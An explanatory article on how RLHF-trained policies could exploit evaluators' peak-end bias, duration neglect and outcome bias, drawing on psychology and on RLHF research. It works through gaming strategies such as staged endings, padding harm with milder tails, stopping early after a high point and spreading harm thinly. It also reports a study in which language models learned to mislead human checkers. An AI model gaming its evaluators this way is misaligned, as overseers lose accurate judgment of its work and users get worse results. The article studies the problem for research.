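# How AI policies can exploit human evaluators' focus on peaks, endings and outcomes

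## How judgments of behaviour become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour. Developers use it when nobody can write down a measure of success that a computer could check, as with a helpful answer or a graceful backflip. They show people samples of the system's behaviour, record which ones they prefer, and train the system to do more of what they preferred. Because the judgments set the goal, any bias in them becomes part of it. When people judge behaviour in retrospect, they often give extra weight to its most striking moment, its ending or its result, so a system trained on such judgments might come to do well at those points and badly elsewhere.

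Suppose a household robot is learning to clear a table. For most of a run it works carelessly, dropping cutlery, stacking plates with food still on them and wiping crumbs onto the floor. In the last few seconds it straightens the chairs and smooths the cloth. The person rating the run mostly remembers the ending and gives a good mark. If training then favours whatever earned good marks, it favours tidy endings, and careful work earlier in the run brings little extra reward. The strength of this effect depends on how training uses the mark to change the robot's behaviour.

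### The training loop

A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that a system uses to choose its next action. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and a *segment*, or clip, is a piece of a trajectory. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error so that its trajectories collect more *reward*, a number attached to each step. A programmer usually writes the rule that produces this number, but in RLHF it comes from people's judgments.

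Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used Atari games and simulated robots to develop the version of the loop that most later work builds on. The current policy acts, and the software takes pairs of one- to two-second clips from the resulting trajectories. A person watches both clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says they can't be compared, in which case the pair is discarded. The researchers then fit a *reward model*, a second neural network that assigns a number to each step, so that the clips people preferred get higher totals. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximize this predicted reward. People then compare clips from the updated policy, and the process repeats.

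A reward model is needed because people are too slow to judge everything a policy does. A policy may need thousands of hours of experience, while the contractors in these experiments took three to five seconds per comparison and spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task. With that feedback, policies on the simulated robots nearly matched ones trained on the true reward after 700 comparisons, and a hopping robot learned backflips from 900. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model estimated the reward for the rest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists other advantages of separating the reward model from the policy: developers can test the reward model on its own, and the policy can keep learning from runs that nobody has labelled.

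Developers of large language models use a similar loop, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes its standard form. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each whole response a single score. The policy, here the language model, maximises that score minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ.

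How much of the table-clearing robot's behaviour people judge at once matters a good deal. A clip of one or two seconds has hardly any middle to neglect. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, and they chose the shortest clips that people could follow without spending extra time working out what was happening. Someone who rates a whole run or a long response must weigh the beginning, middle and end against each other.

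### The comparison formula

To turn choices into numbers, whoever builds a reward model needs a hypothesis about how people choose. The standard one is:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × (G(A) − G(B)))

A and B are the two clips, P is the probability that the person picks A, and G(A) and G(B) are the sums of the rewards of all the steps in each clip. The sigmoid is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives one half, and a large positive difference gives nearly one. β (beta) sets how strongly the difference between the totals affects the choice. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to pick either clip, and as β grows they pick the one with the higher total almost every time. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, leave β out for most purposes because multiplying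 every reward by a constant has the same effect as changing β. The formula is a case of the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons from 1952. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds that one beats the other.

Suppose each run of the robot has ten steps, a careful step is worth 1, a careless step is worth 0, and β is 0.5. Run A is careless for nine steps and careful in the last, so G(A) = 1. Run B is careful for nine steps and careless in the last, so G(B) = 9. Under the formula, the probability that a person picks A is sigmoid(0.5 × (1 − 9)) = sigmoid(−4), or about 0.018, which is about two in a hundred comparisons. But someone who mostly remembers the last step might pick A nearly every time.

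Unlike this person, the formula counts every step equally, wherever it falls, because it adds them up. If B's fumble moved from the last step to the third, G(B) would still be 9. Christiano and colleagues note that their equation can be read as modelling a person who is indifferent to when things happen in a clip, and that one could instead infer how the person discounts time. Weights that depend on a step's position could represent someone who cares more about later steps, but not someone who focuses on the most striking step, because which step that is depends on all the others.

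In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2021) state that modelling an evaluation as a sum over steps assumes that the evaluator judges each step independently, then adds up the results accurately, giving each equal weight. They defend this assumption as simple and mathematically convenient, but concede that it has little psychological support and cite the peak-end rule as a reason to doubt it when people watch video.

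Christiano and colleagues allow for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which in the example would raise the expected share of choices for A from about 2% to about 7%. Random errors average out over many comparisons, but a consistent bias towards good endings does not, and the fitting procedure cannot distinguish it from a real preference.

That procedure adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's choice. The penalty is about 0.02 if the person picks run B and about 4 if they pick run A. One way to reduce the larger penalty is to raise the predicted reward for something run A shows and run B lacks. A tidy last scene is an obvious candidate, but there may be others. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for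 Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that comparisons constrain only the relative order of clips, so different per-step rewards can fit the same choices.

### How people depart from the sum

Psychologists had named the relevant habits well before anyone trained a neural network on human preferences. The *peak-end rule* is the tendency to judge an episode by its most intense and last moments. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, contrast it with "temporal integration", in which equal stretches of time get equal weight and the overall judgment is the area under the curve. G in the comparison formula uses the same arithmetic. In their account, people instead average a few remembered snapshots and give most moments no weight.

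Fredrickson and Kahneman define *duration neglect* as an episode's length having little or no independent effect on how people judge it in retrospect. In RLHF, the two clips being compared are usually equally long, so duration neglect would matter mainly for how long a behaviour lasts within a clip. An evaluator with this tendency would mark the robot down for careless work, but hardly more for nine careless steps than for three.

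*Outcome bias* is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked people to rate a physician's decision to operate on a man with a heart condition, given an 8% risk that the operation would kill him. In some versions of the story the operation succeeded, and in others the man died. People rated the decision higher when he lived, even though the risk was the same in both cases.

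Much of the early work on peaks and endings was about how people remember their own pleasure and discomfort, which differs from rating a robot. How well the findings carry over to such ratings has to be tested. Even for people's memories of their own experiences, Fredrickson (2002), in *Extracting meaning from past affective experiences*, calls the evidence for the peak-end rule "robust, but qualified".

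### True return, judged score and learned reward

"The reward" in RLHF can refer to at least three quantities, and the problem arises from the differences between them.

The *true return* is the sum, over a trajectory, of what the people concerned value at each step. If the household cares more about how the table looks at the end than about how it got that way, that preference is part of the true return, and an evaluator who gives the ending extra weight is not making a mistake. The *judged score* is how good the evaluator thinks the trajectory is. The *learned reward* is the total that the reward model assigns to the trajectory, and it is the only one of the three that the policy is directly trained to increase.

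*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes nearly the same distinctions for language models. It separates an oracle reward (whether an answer or program is correct), a human reward (how people judge it under time pressure) and a cheaper proxy that replaces the human reward during training. The oracle reward scores a finished answer instead of adding up steps, so it corresponds only loosely to true return, but the same reasoning applies.

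With all three on a common scale, the gap between what people want and what the policy trains on splits in two:

true return − learned reward = (true return − judged score) + (judged score − learned reward)

The second bracket is the reward model's error, and a policy can exploit it without fooling anybody. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong. When they fitted the reward model only to comparisons from the beginning of training, it captured just part of the true reward. Some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, producing very long volleys that repeated the same events. A person who watched one of these volleys would presumably have marked it down, and the researchers addressed the problem by collecting new comparisons as the policy changed. In language models, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, a policy may repeat rare tokens (fragments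 of text) that happen to trigger a quirk in the reward model, and a typical run looks healthy because the training reward keeps climbing, while scores on other evaluations peak and then fall.

The first bracket is the evaluator's own error, in which the person looks at the behaviour and mistakenly approves it. Wen and colleagues measured this error by training language models with RLHF to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had three minutes to check each answer and ten to check each program. After RLHF, they approved answers more often by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward model, and programs by 14.3 points, although correctness barely changed.

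In the programming half of that experiment, the researchers designed the training signal to imitate the evaluators. People in a pilot study had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. This signal matched the human judgments almost as well as the judges matched one another, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63. The model trained on it still produced wrong programs that got past people more often, and a more faithful reward model would not have helped much. The evaluators' weakness was that they checked too little, which has nothing to do with endings, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the table-clearing robot.

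The two kinds of error need different fixes. New comparisons can correct a reward model that predicts its evaluators' judgments wrongly. If the evaluators themselves favour good endings, new comparisons from the same people under the same conditions will have the same bias, and the reward model will get better at predicting it. Similarly, more comparisons made through the same camera would not correct the mistaken impression that the simulated robot hand was grasping an object. Wen and colleagues point out that exploiting people is also harder for the policy than exploiting the reward model, because the policy trains only against the reward model and a trick has to work on both.

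The robot will neglect the table only if three conditions hold together. First, evaluators must weight moments unequally, in a way that departs from what they or the people they stand in for value. Second, the learned reward must keep that weighting, although the comparison formula doesn't include it and the reward model may receive only one step at a time. Third, the optimizer must find behaviour that earns more reward because of it. For that, a tidy last scene must be within the robot's reach, be easier than careful work throughout, and turn up often enough during training for the reward to reinforce it. No published experiment seems to have tested these conditions jointly, by training a policy on real end-weighted judgments and then measuring the rest of its behaviour.

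## When evaluators weight peaks and endings, and when they are right to

Psychologists have good evidence that people overweight peaks and endings in some conditions. An evaluator who scores the table-clearing robot highly for its last few seconds may be neglecting the rest of the run, or may have noticed that the robot left the kitchen in a good state for whatever comes next. A policy could learn to exploit the neglect during training, but paying attention to the state of the kitchen is part of judging well.

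### The cold-water experiment

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the students kept one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while hidden pumps warmed the water to about 15°C. Most students found the warmer water less painful, though still unpleasant. The students expected a third trial, and the experimenter let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

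Twenty-two of the 32 (69%) chose the long trial. It contained all the pain of the short trial plus half a minute more, so nobody trying to minimize pain would have picked it. The students reported their discomfort throughout on a dial from 0 to 14, and at the 60-second mark the average readings were almost the same in both trials (8.44 and 8.34). The extra half-minute seems to explain the preference. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points during it, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the 11 who felt little or no relief. The dial might have drawn attention to particular moments, so the researchers repeated the experiment without it, and 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

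Seventeen of the original 32 students correctly reported that the long trial lasted longer. This knowledge hardly affected their choices, since the correlation between the choice and the judged difference in length was only 0.16. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people had the information and didn't use it. Likewise, a reviewer of the robot might be able to describe the careless middle of a run if asked, but still ignore it when choosing a mark.

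The researchers call the preference for the long trial a mistake. They doubt that anyone who had just spent 60 seconds in 14°C water would choose another 30 seconds in slowly warming water over a dry towel.

Doctors later tried something similar in a randomized trial of colonoscopy, described in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025). For some patients, the doctor added a short interval at the end by leaving the tip of the instrument still. These patients found the final moments less painful, rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant and came back for repeat examinations more often.

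### How far the rule extends

Both of these experiments changed only the ending, so they can show that the ending mattered. Most studies of the peak-end rule record how people feel during an episode and check which moments best predict their later verdict. *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from such research. The peak and end correlated with later evaluations at 0.581 (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661), which is a large effect, while the length of the episode had essentially no effect. The peak and end predicted evaluations better than the beginning, the least intense moment or the overall trend did, but only about as well as the plain average of the whole episode.

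This last result makes the correlations hard to interpret. An episode with a bad peak and a bad end usually has a bad average too, so a verdict that correlates closely with the peak and end may also reflect the middle. In *Mental effort and discomfort* (Hsu, Propp and colleagues, 2018), 401 people did mental arithmetic and rated their discomfort about once a minute. Their later ratings correlated at 0.84 with the peak, 0.76 with the end and 0.86 with the average. The number of blocks they had worked through, from five to nine, made no difference.

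It matters for AI training whether people's judgments follow the end of an episode or its average. The two usually go together, but a policy that improved only its endings would break that link, and we can't tell from correlations in ordinary episodes how people would judge the result. The cold-water experiment does break the link, but only for a minute or so of pain.

The rule also predicts ratings less well for long, mixed or mild episodes. In *From Experience to Memory*, Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019) showed 40 students a 14-minute virtual-reality film that begins cheerfully and turns violent. How positive or negative students felt at the end did not significantly predict their overall ratings of their feelings, either straight afterwards or about a week later. At first, the most positive moment was the best predictor, accounting for 42% of the variation in overall ratings, against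 29% for the average across the film. A week later, the average accounted for 46% and the most positive moment for 24%. The sample was small, and students rated each part only after watching the film, so these ratings also relied partly on memory.

*End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews further exceptions. One study used the day reconstruction method, in which people divide a day into episodes and rate each one. Across three national samples, the average episode rating, weighted by duration, best predicted how people rated the whole day, and they largely ignored its end. Peaks mattered mainly when people made comparative judgments. The average was also the best predictor of how people rated holidays of two to 16 days. People who rated meals neglected duration but gave the peak and end hardly any extra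 weight. The effect also weakens with time. The peak and end of a holiday still predicted people's evaluations after three weeks, but not after seven.

Back (2025) found that peak and end effects on people's judgments of their own well-being depended on whether the question was global or more specific, and on whether a "peak" meant a momentary state, a day or a week.

### Reviewing behaviour instead of undergoing it

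Some of these limits offer little reassurance about RLHF. Raters usually judge within seconds or minutes, long before the effect would fade. They also often compare two samples, and comparisons are where peaks mattered in the day-reconstruction study. But watching a robot stack plates is a mild experience, and averaging seems to describe mild experiences fairly well. A viewer who sees two clips looping side by side can also rewatch the middle, which might weaken the effect.

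A rater judging a robot feels none of its successes and failures, but there is some evidence that people also weight peaks and endings when they judge someone else's experience. In an experiment by Varey and Kahneman, which Kahneman and colleagues summarize, people read a series of discomfort ratings that someone else had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant episode. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it added five more minutes of discomfort. The average rating falls only slightly, from 5 to 4.75, whereas the average of the peak and the end falls from 8 to 6. Across all the series, the average of the peak and the end accounted for 94% of the variation in people's judgments, and adding duration accounted for only 3% more.

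Doctors and nurses showed the same pattern when they estimated how much discomfort colonoscopy patients had suffered. Their estimates depended mainly on the worst and final moments, and the length of the procedure, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes, had no detectable influence.

These observers were still judging discomfort. A rater who asks how well the robot cleared the table is judging the quality of its work, and might count errors or check the result against a standard. A survey by Li and colleagues comes somewhat closer to this. It asked 324 outpatients to rate parts of a consultation and how much they trusted the physician. Trust correlated at 0.861 with ratings of the end of the visit, 0.839 with ratings of the process, and 0.830 with ratings of the perceived peak. These differences are small, and patients gave all the ratings in one sitting, so a good overall impression could have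 raised every one of them. The survey can't show that the ending had a special influence.

Research on robots offers a more relevant but less direct test. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections by 120 people who watched a robot arm pick up and place objects and could stop and redirect it. The paper compares two hypotheses about what precedes a correction. Under steady decline, the robot's behaviour seems to the person to get steadily worse until they intervene. Under "peak-and-drop", inspired by the peak-end rule, the behaviour seems to improve to a high point and then get worse.

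Each hypothesis implies an ordering of the moments before a correction, from better to worse. Wang trained neural networks to assign values that respected these orderings, then tested whether the values helped to identify the goal of the task and to predict when the person would intervene. Steady decline fitted better on both tests:

| Test (lower is better) | Steady decline | Peak-and-drop |
|---|---|---|
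| Mismatch with the true goal (KL divergence) | 0.159 | 0.239 |
| Average error in predicting the time until intervention | 0.94 seconds | 1.11 seconds |

The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly for the goal but not for the timing. Shuffling the values made the timing predictions worse under both hypotheses, so their order carried information that the values alone did not.

This is mild evidence that people who can interrupt a robot track its behaviour as it deteriorates, rather than react to a fall from a memorable high point. The participants judged live, so the study doesn't show how they would rate a whole run afterwards. Every run in the data also led to a correction, which favours hypotheses in which behaviour gets worse. The study didn't use the learned values to train a robot.

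### Why the final state can deserve extra weight

Many clips in RLHF come from the middle of a task, so their last frame shows the situation the system has to continue from. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, the car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The second car loses some reward for the scrape, so the first clip has the higher total. Most people would presumably still prefer the second, and they'd be right to, because the first ends just before a disaster.

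To capture this, the researchers replace the sum of rewards with *regret*, a measure of how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is:

regret = V(start) − (G + V(end))

G is the total reward within the clip, as before. V(start) and V(end) are the values of its first and last states, meaning the total reward that the best possible policy would collect from that state onwards. A clip in which every action is optimal has zero regret. When chance affects the results, the researchers compare each action with the best one available, so that good or bad luck drops out. The probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B becomes:

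P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × (regret(B) − regret(A)))

Two clips of the table-clearing robot each show the first four steps of a ten-step run. A careful step is still worth 1, a careless step 0, and β is 0.5. A perfect robot would earn 10 from the start, so V(start) = 10 for both clips. Both contain three careful steps and one careless one, so G = 3. In clip A, the careless step is fumbling a spoon, which has no later consequences. A perfect robot could still earn 1 on each of the six remaining steps, so V(end) = 6. In clip B, the careless step leaves a tray of glasses hanging over the edge of the counter. Even a perfect robot would need two of the remaining steps to move the tray to safety and would earn nothing for them, so V(end) = 4.

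Under the original comparison formula, the clips are tied, so a person should pick each half the time. The regret of clip A is 10 − (3 + 6) = 1 and that of clip B is 10 − (3 + 4) = 3, so under regret the probability of choosing A is sigmoid(0.5 × (3 − 1)) = sigmoid(1), or about 73%. Someone who chose A because of how clip B ended would be reasoning soundly about what the robot could do next.

This kind of judgment also gives a reward model information that reward totals leave out. In another example from Knox and colleagues, an agent loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there quickly. If every step instead earned one point, the best policy would be to avoid the goal and keep collecting points. Yet the difference between the totals of any two equally long clips would stay the same, so the original formula would predict the same choices. They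 prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret would recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, whereas comparisons based on totals sometimes would not.

They also tested which formula better described real people's choices. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform compared clips from a delivery game played on a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move deducted a small amount that depended on the road surface. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than total reward did, and reward functions fitted using regret led to better-performing policies.

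This suggests that people consider where a clip leads, at least in a simple game, but it doesn't rule out a bias towards endings. A final state with good prospects will often look good too, so the choices of someone who merely liked attractive endings might also fit the regret formula better than the sum. The starting state helps to separate the two explanations, because the regret formula gives a clip less credit if it began in a favourable position, and someone swayed only by endings would have no reason to make that adjustment.

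Regret does not justify end-weighting once a task is over. If two runs start in the same state, have predictable results and continue until no reward remains to be earned, V(end) is zero for both and the formula gives the same probabilities as the sum. In the earlier pair of complete ten-step runs, the run with nine careless steps and a careful last step would still win only about 2% of comparisons. A tidy table may well be useful after the run, but that benefit should be counted in the true return.

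### Judging the future of an imperfect system

V(end) assumes perfect behaviour after the clip, which real systems seldom manage. A clumsy robot might knock the overhanging tray to the floor, making the last state of clip B worth much less than 4. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the perfect policy with the one the evaluator expects the system to follow. It compares a short road along the edge of a cliff with a longer road well away from it. The short road is better for a car that will drive perfectly, but a car that makes mistakes could go over the edge.

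One experiment tested the effect of wrong expectations with simulated evaluators in a small grid world containing cliffs. When the trained agent made a random move half the time, evaluators who assumed it would make none produced an average return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 for evaluators who knew its error rate. Excessive pessimism also lowered returns. When the agent made no random moves, evaluators who expected them half the time reduced the average return from 7.92 to 3.47. Correct expectations usually, but not always, gave the best results.

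One study found that such expectations can shift. Some participants first watched a simulated car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw no introductory video. They all then compared pairs of clips showing faster and more cautious driving. Those who had seen the crashes leaned slightly more towards caution than those who had seen good driving. This difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the third. So an evaluator can have a good reason to pay attention to the end state and still misjudge its value.

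### A test for telling error from inference

Evaluators are right to give an ending extra weight to the extent that the weight reflects what the final state makes possible, given how the system is likely to behave from there. They are making an error if the weight reflects only the ending's position or vividness. Researchers could separate these influences by changing one and holding the other fixed. For example, they might add a flourish to the end of clip A, such as the robot smoothing the cloth, without changing the work done or the work left to do. Evaluators who then gave the clip a higher mark would be responding to presentation. Researchers might also make the overhanging tray in clip B less conspicuous but keep it visible. A sound evaluator who noticed the tray would still mark the clip down just as much.

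Another check is to tell evaluators whether the robot will continue after the clip. If nothing follows, the weight they give to the final state should shrink. The cold-water choices fail this test, because both trials ended with the hand out of the water and the students had no apparent reason to value the warmer half-minute for its effect on what came afterwards.

Giving peaks extra weight needs a slightly different justification, because the regret formula has no separate term for the most intense moment. If the robot breaks a plate, the formula counts the loss once in the reward, and again only if the pieces make the rest of the job harder. An evaluator might still reasonably give a dramatic failure more weight as evidence of what the robot will do in other runs, but that depends on how likely the failure is to recur, not on how memorable it was.

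Such tests are easiest in games like the delivery task, where researchers know the rewards and can calculate the value of every state. For a household robot, they could run the current policy many times from each clip's final state and have people who haven't seen the original ending score the work that follows. If the endings evaluators liked most did not lead to better work, the evaluators would probably be rewarding those endings for their own sake.

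## What behaviour scores best under a peak- and end-weighted judgment

If the people rating the table-clearing robot fail those checks and mark up striking moments and good endings for their own sake, some ways of working would earn higher marks than steady, careful work. Simple arithmetic shows which ones, even before considering a reward model or training. The weights and quality scores in the worked examples are illustrative, chosen to keep the sums easy. No study seems to have measured such weights for people who rate AI systems.

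### A score with three weights

Give each step of a run a quality, where zero is neutral, positive numbers are good work and negative numbers are harm. The true return is the sum of these qualities. Let the judged score be:

H = a × peak + b × end + (1 − a − b) × mean

The peak is the quality of the step furthest from zero, which is the best step in a run of good work and the worst step in a run of harm. The end is the quality of the last step, and the mean is the average quality over all steps. The weights a and b are at least zero and add up to at most one, and the mean has weight 1 − a − b. If a and b are both zero, H ranks equally long runs in the same order as the true return does.

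People's ratings give some support to a mixture like this. In the mental arithmetic study by Hsu and colleagues, the average, the peak and the end each explained some variation in later ratings that the other two did not, while the total explained none. In *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory* (Lim, Yoon and colleagues, 2020), 66 men rated pictures of women one at a time, then rated their overall satisfaction with short sequences of them. The average of the individual ratings predicted the overall rating best, but the peak and the end were also significant predictors.

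Suppose a task has ten steps and a = b = 0.4. One robot works steadily at quality 6. Its total is 60, and H = 6 because its peak, end and mean are all 6. A second robot works at quality 2 for nine steps and at quality 10 in the last. Its total is 28 and its mean is 2.8, but H = 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 2.8 = 8.56. The second robot does less than half as much good but scores much higher. Its last step is a *staged ending*, a final moment that raises the judged score by more than it raises the true return.

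Quality in the middle steps adds little to H. One more unit in a middle step raises the mean by 0.1 and H by 0.02. If the last step is also the peak, one more unit there raises H by 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.02 = 0.82, which is 41 times as much. A robot that maximizes H would therefore give up as many as 41 units of quality in the middle to gain one at the end, even though giving up more than one lowers the true return.

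The steady robot always scores 6 and the other scores 2.8 + 7.2 × (a + b), so the preference flips when a + b passes about 0.44. This threshold depends on which robots are compared. A robot that works at quality 5 for nine steps and 10 in the last has a total of 55, slightly worse than the steady robot's 60, but it scores higher once a + b passes about 0.11. Small weights limit how much good work a robot would sacrifice for a better ending, but they don't remove the incentive to sacrifice some.

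Longer tasks increase the last step's advantage over a middle step. With T steps, the last step is worth 1 + T × (a + b)/(1 − a − b) times as much as a middle step, again assuming that it is also the peak. Even with a + b at only 0.2, the ratio is 3.5 for ten steps and 26 for a hundred. This assumes that evaluators treat only the final step as the end, however long the run is, which may be wrong. For long sequences, Lim and colleagues found that a model limited to a window of recent pictures fitted better than one that used them all. If the "end" covers the last several steps, a robot has to keep up its good ending for longer, which takes more effort.

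The best strategy also depends on which extreme moment people remember. *Which Moments Matter?* (2026), a study of public transport, found that a trip's worst moment and its end best predicted how passengers rated it afterwards. If the weight a applies to the worst step instead of the peak, the steady robot still scores 6, but the robot with the brilliant last step scores 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 2.8 = 5.36 and loses. One good moment impresses this kind of evaluator less, but a strong ending still raises the score. The robot that works at quality 5 and finishes with a 10 scores 7.1 and beats the steady robot.

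### Adding a milder tail to a bad episode

So far the runs have all had the same length. If a policy can also affect how long a run lasts, it can change its mark by adding steps or leaving them out. Suppose a run has had n steps with mean m, and the last of them had quality e. Adding a step of quality q that does not set a new peak changes H by:

b × (q − e) + (1 − a − b) × (q − m)/(n + 1)

Both terms are positive if the new step is better than the last one and better than the average, even if the new step is itself harmful. Say the robot has done three steps of damage at −8 each. The total is −24 and H is −8. If it adds a fourth step at −2, the total falls to −26, but H rises to −5.3. A fifth step at −2 would raise H slightly again, to −5.12.

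This incentive doesn't depend on giving the ending extra weight. An evaluator who averaged the steps would raise the score from −8 to −6.5 after the fourth one, because an average ignores how long the harm lasted. A robot would usually score higher still by adding a neutral or useful step, so we should expect it to add a harmful one only when every way of continuing does some harm.

Doctors deliberately added such a tail, lasting up to three minutes, in the randomized colonoscopy trial of 682 outpatients (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003, *Memories of colonoscopy*). Staff opened the envelope with the assignment only at the final stage of the procedure, so they could not treat the groups differently before then. Patients had agreed to take part, but nobody told them which group they were in.

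The worst pain was about the same in both groups. Pain in the last three minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 with the extended ending and 2.5 without it, and patients later rated the total discomfort at 4.4 and 4.9 respectively. The effect on behaviour is less certain. Over a median of about five years, 53% of the extended group and 48% of the other group came back for another colonoscopy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' medical history, the reason for the examination and what the doctor had found.

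The correlations in this trial also suggest that a weight of 0.4 on the end may be too high. Patients' ratings correlated at 0.56 with their average pain, 0.44 with the peak and 0.33 with the final minutes. Correlations are not weights, but it seems unlikely that these patients mostly ignored their average pain.

A later trial found no benefit from a milder ending. In *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, Elmberg and Ekström (2020) randomized 92 people at the end of a cycling test either to stop or to pedal gently for two more minutes. Those who pedalled on finished almost one point less breathless on a ten-point scale, but half an hour later they remembered about as much breathlessness as the others (5.51 against 5.73).

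With b = 0.4, H would predict a difference of roughly 0.4 points from the ending alone. The trial was too small to exclude this effect; its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.45 to 0.90. A further analysis of the 47 people who pedalled on is harder to reconcile with a large b. After accounting for peak breathlessness, the researchers estimated the weight of the end at −0.07, with an upper limit of 0.25. So a milder ending sometimes improves people's memory of an episode, but a policy could not rely on this.

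#### Is it wrong to improve the memory by adding pain?

*Preferring more pain to less* (2013), a philosopher's blog post, quotes Kahneman asking whether a physician who could stop a painful examination should instead seek the patient's consent to prolong it, so that the patient remembers it as less unpleasant.

In *More pain or less?*, Broome (1996) argues that the surgeon should stop. He holds that pain is bad in itself, whoever feels it and whenever it comes in an episode, so there should be as little of it as possible. On this view, the patient's later preference for the longer procedure gives the surgeon no reason to cause more pain. In *The choice between current and retrospective evaluations of pain*, Beardman (2000) rejects that explanation and doubts the intuition behind it. She offers other interpretations of Kahneman's results, each highlighting a different value that could affect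 what the surgeon should do. *Our choice between actual and remembered pain and our flawed preferences* (2000) draws on pain science to support her and agrees that a preference based on a false memory of pain need not be irrational.

Armitage examines the medical ethics of the practice. It could benefit patients if it brings them back for screening that catches disease early, and it costs the health system very little. But patients would probably regard extra pain with no immediate clinical benefit as significant, so a doctor who doesn't tell them about it prevents them from making an informed decision. Explaining it may destroy the effect, though nobody has tested this. The doctrine of double effect permits some harms that a doctor foresees but does not intend, but Armitage thinks it does not justify the practice because the doctor intends the extra pain as the means to a better memory.

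The argument for prolonging a colonoscopy is that a better memory of it has benefits, such as making the patient more willing to return. Adding harmless steps to the end of a robot's behaviour usually has no comparable benefit, because improving the evaluator's impression of the three damaging steps doesn't repair the damage.

### Stopping after a high point

Under the same formula, the robot can score higher by stopping early when things are going well. Suppose it does a step of quality 5 and then one of quality 9, and three routine steps of quality 5 remain. If it stops now, its total is 14 and its score is H = 0.4 × 9 + 0.4 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.6. If it finishes the job, the total rises to 29 but H falls to 6.76, because the run now has an ordinary ending and a lower average. If it did just one more step, that step would need a quality of at least about 8.7 to keep H from falling. Even if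 it finished the job and raised the last step to quality 9, it would score only 8.52.

Broome describes a human version of this, in which people judge a short concert that ends soon after its best piece to be better than a longer one that continues with pleasant but less exciting music. He thinks we should usually accept this judgment, because enjoyment gets its value from how much the person enjoying it values it, so someone who prefers to leave early loses nothing by missing the rest.

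This defence doesn't apply to most work people give AI systems. The household wants the plates cleared, and the three missing steps leave plates on the table however well the robot performed just before it stopped. An evaluator who knows how much work there was will probably notice. The incentive to stop early is stronger when the amount of work is open-ended, such as searching for errors in a long document. A system that stopped after finding one impressive error might get a better mark than one that went on to find ten dull ones, and the evaluator would have no obvious sign that anything was missing.

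### Spreading harm thinly

The effect on harm is clearest when the mean has no weight, so let a = b = 0.5. A robot that scuffs a plate at each of ten steps, doing 1 unit of harm each time, has a peak of −1 and an end of −1, so H = −1. A robot that breaks a bowl early on, doing 6 units of harm, and then works neutrally to the end has a peak of −6 and an end of 0, so H = −3. The robot that scuffs the plates gets the better score even though it does more total harm, 10 units compared with 6.

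A hundred scuffs would still score −1. Under these weights, a policy should accept any number of harms of size 1 to avoid a single early harm larger than 2. Giving some weight to the mean doesn't necessarily change the order. With a = b = 0.4, the original ten-step runs score −1 and −2.52.

A single serious harm may be worse than many small ones, but its own score should reflect that. If breaking the bowl matters more to the household than ten scuffs, it should count as more than 10. The evaluator errs by giving ten scuffs the same mark as a hundred.

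This is duration neglect, and the colonoscopy patients showed it too. Longer procedures generally involved more total pain, but their length correlated at only 0.10 with patients' ratings of total discomfort.

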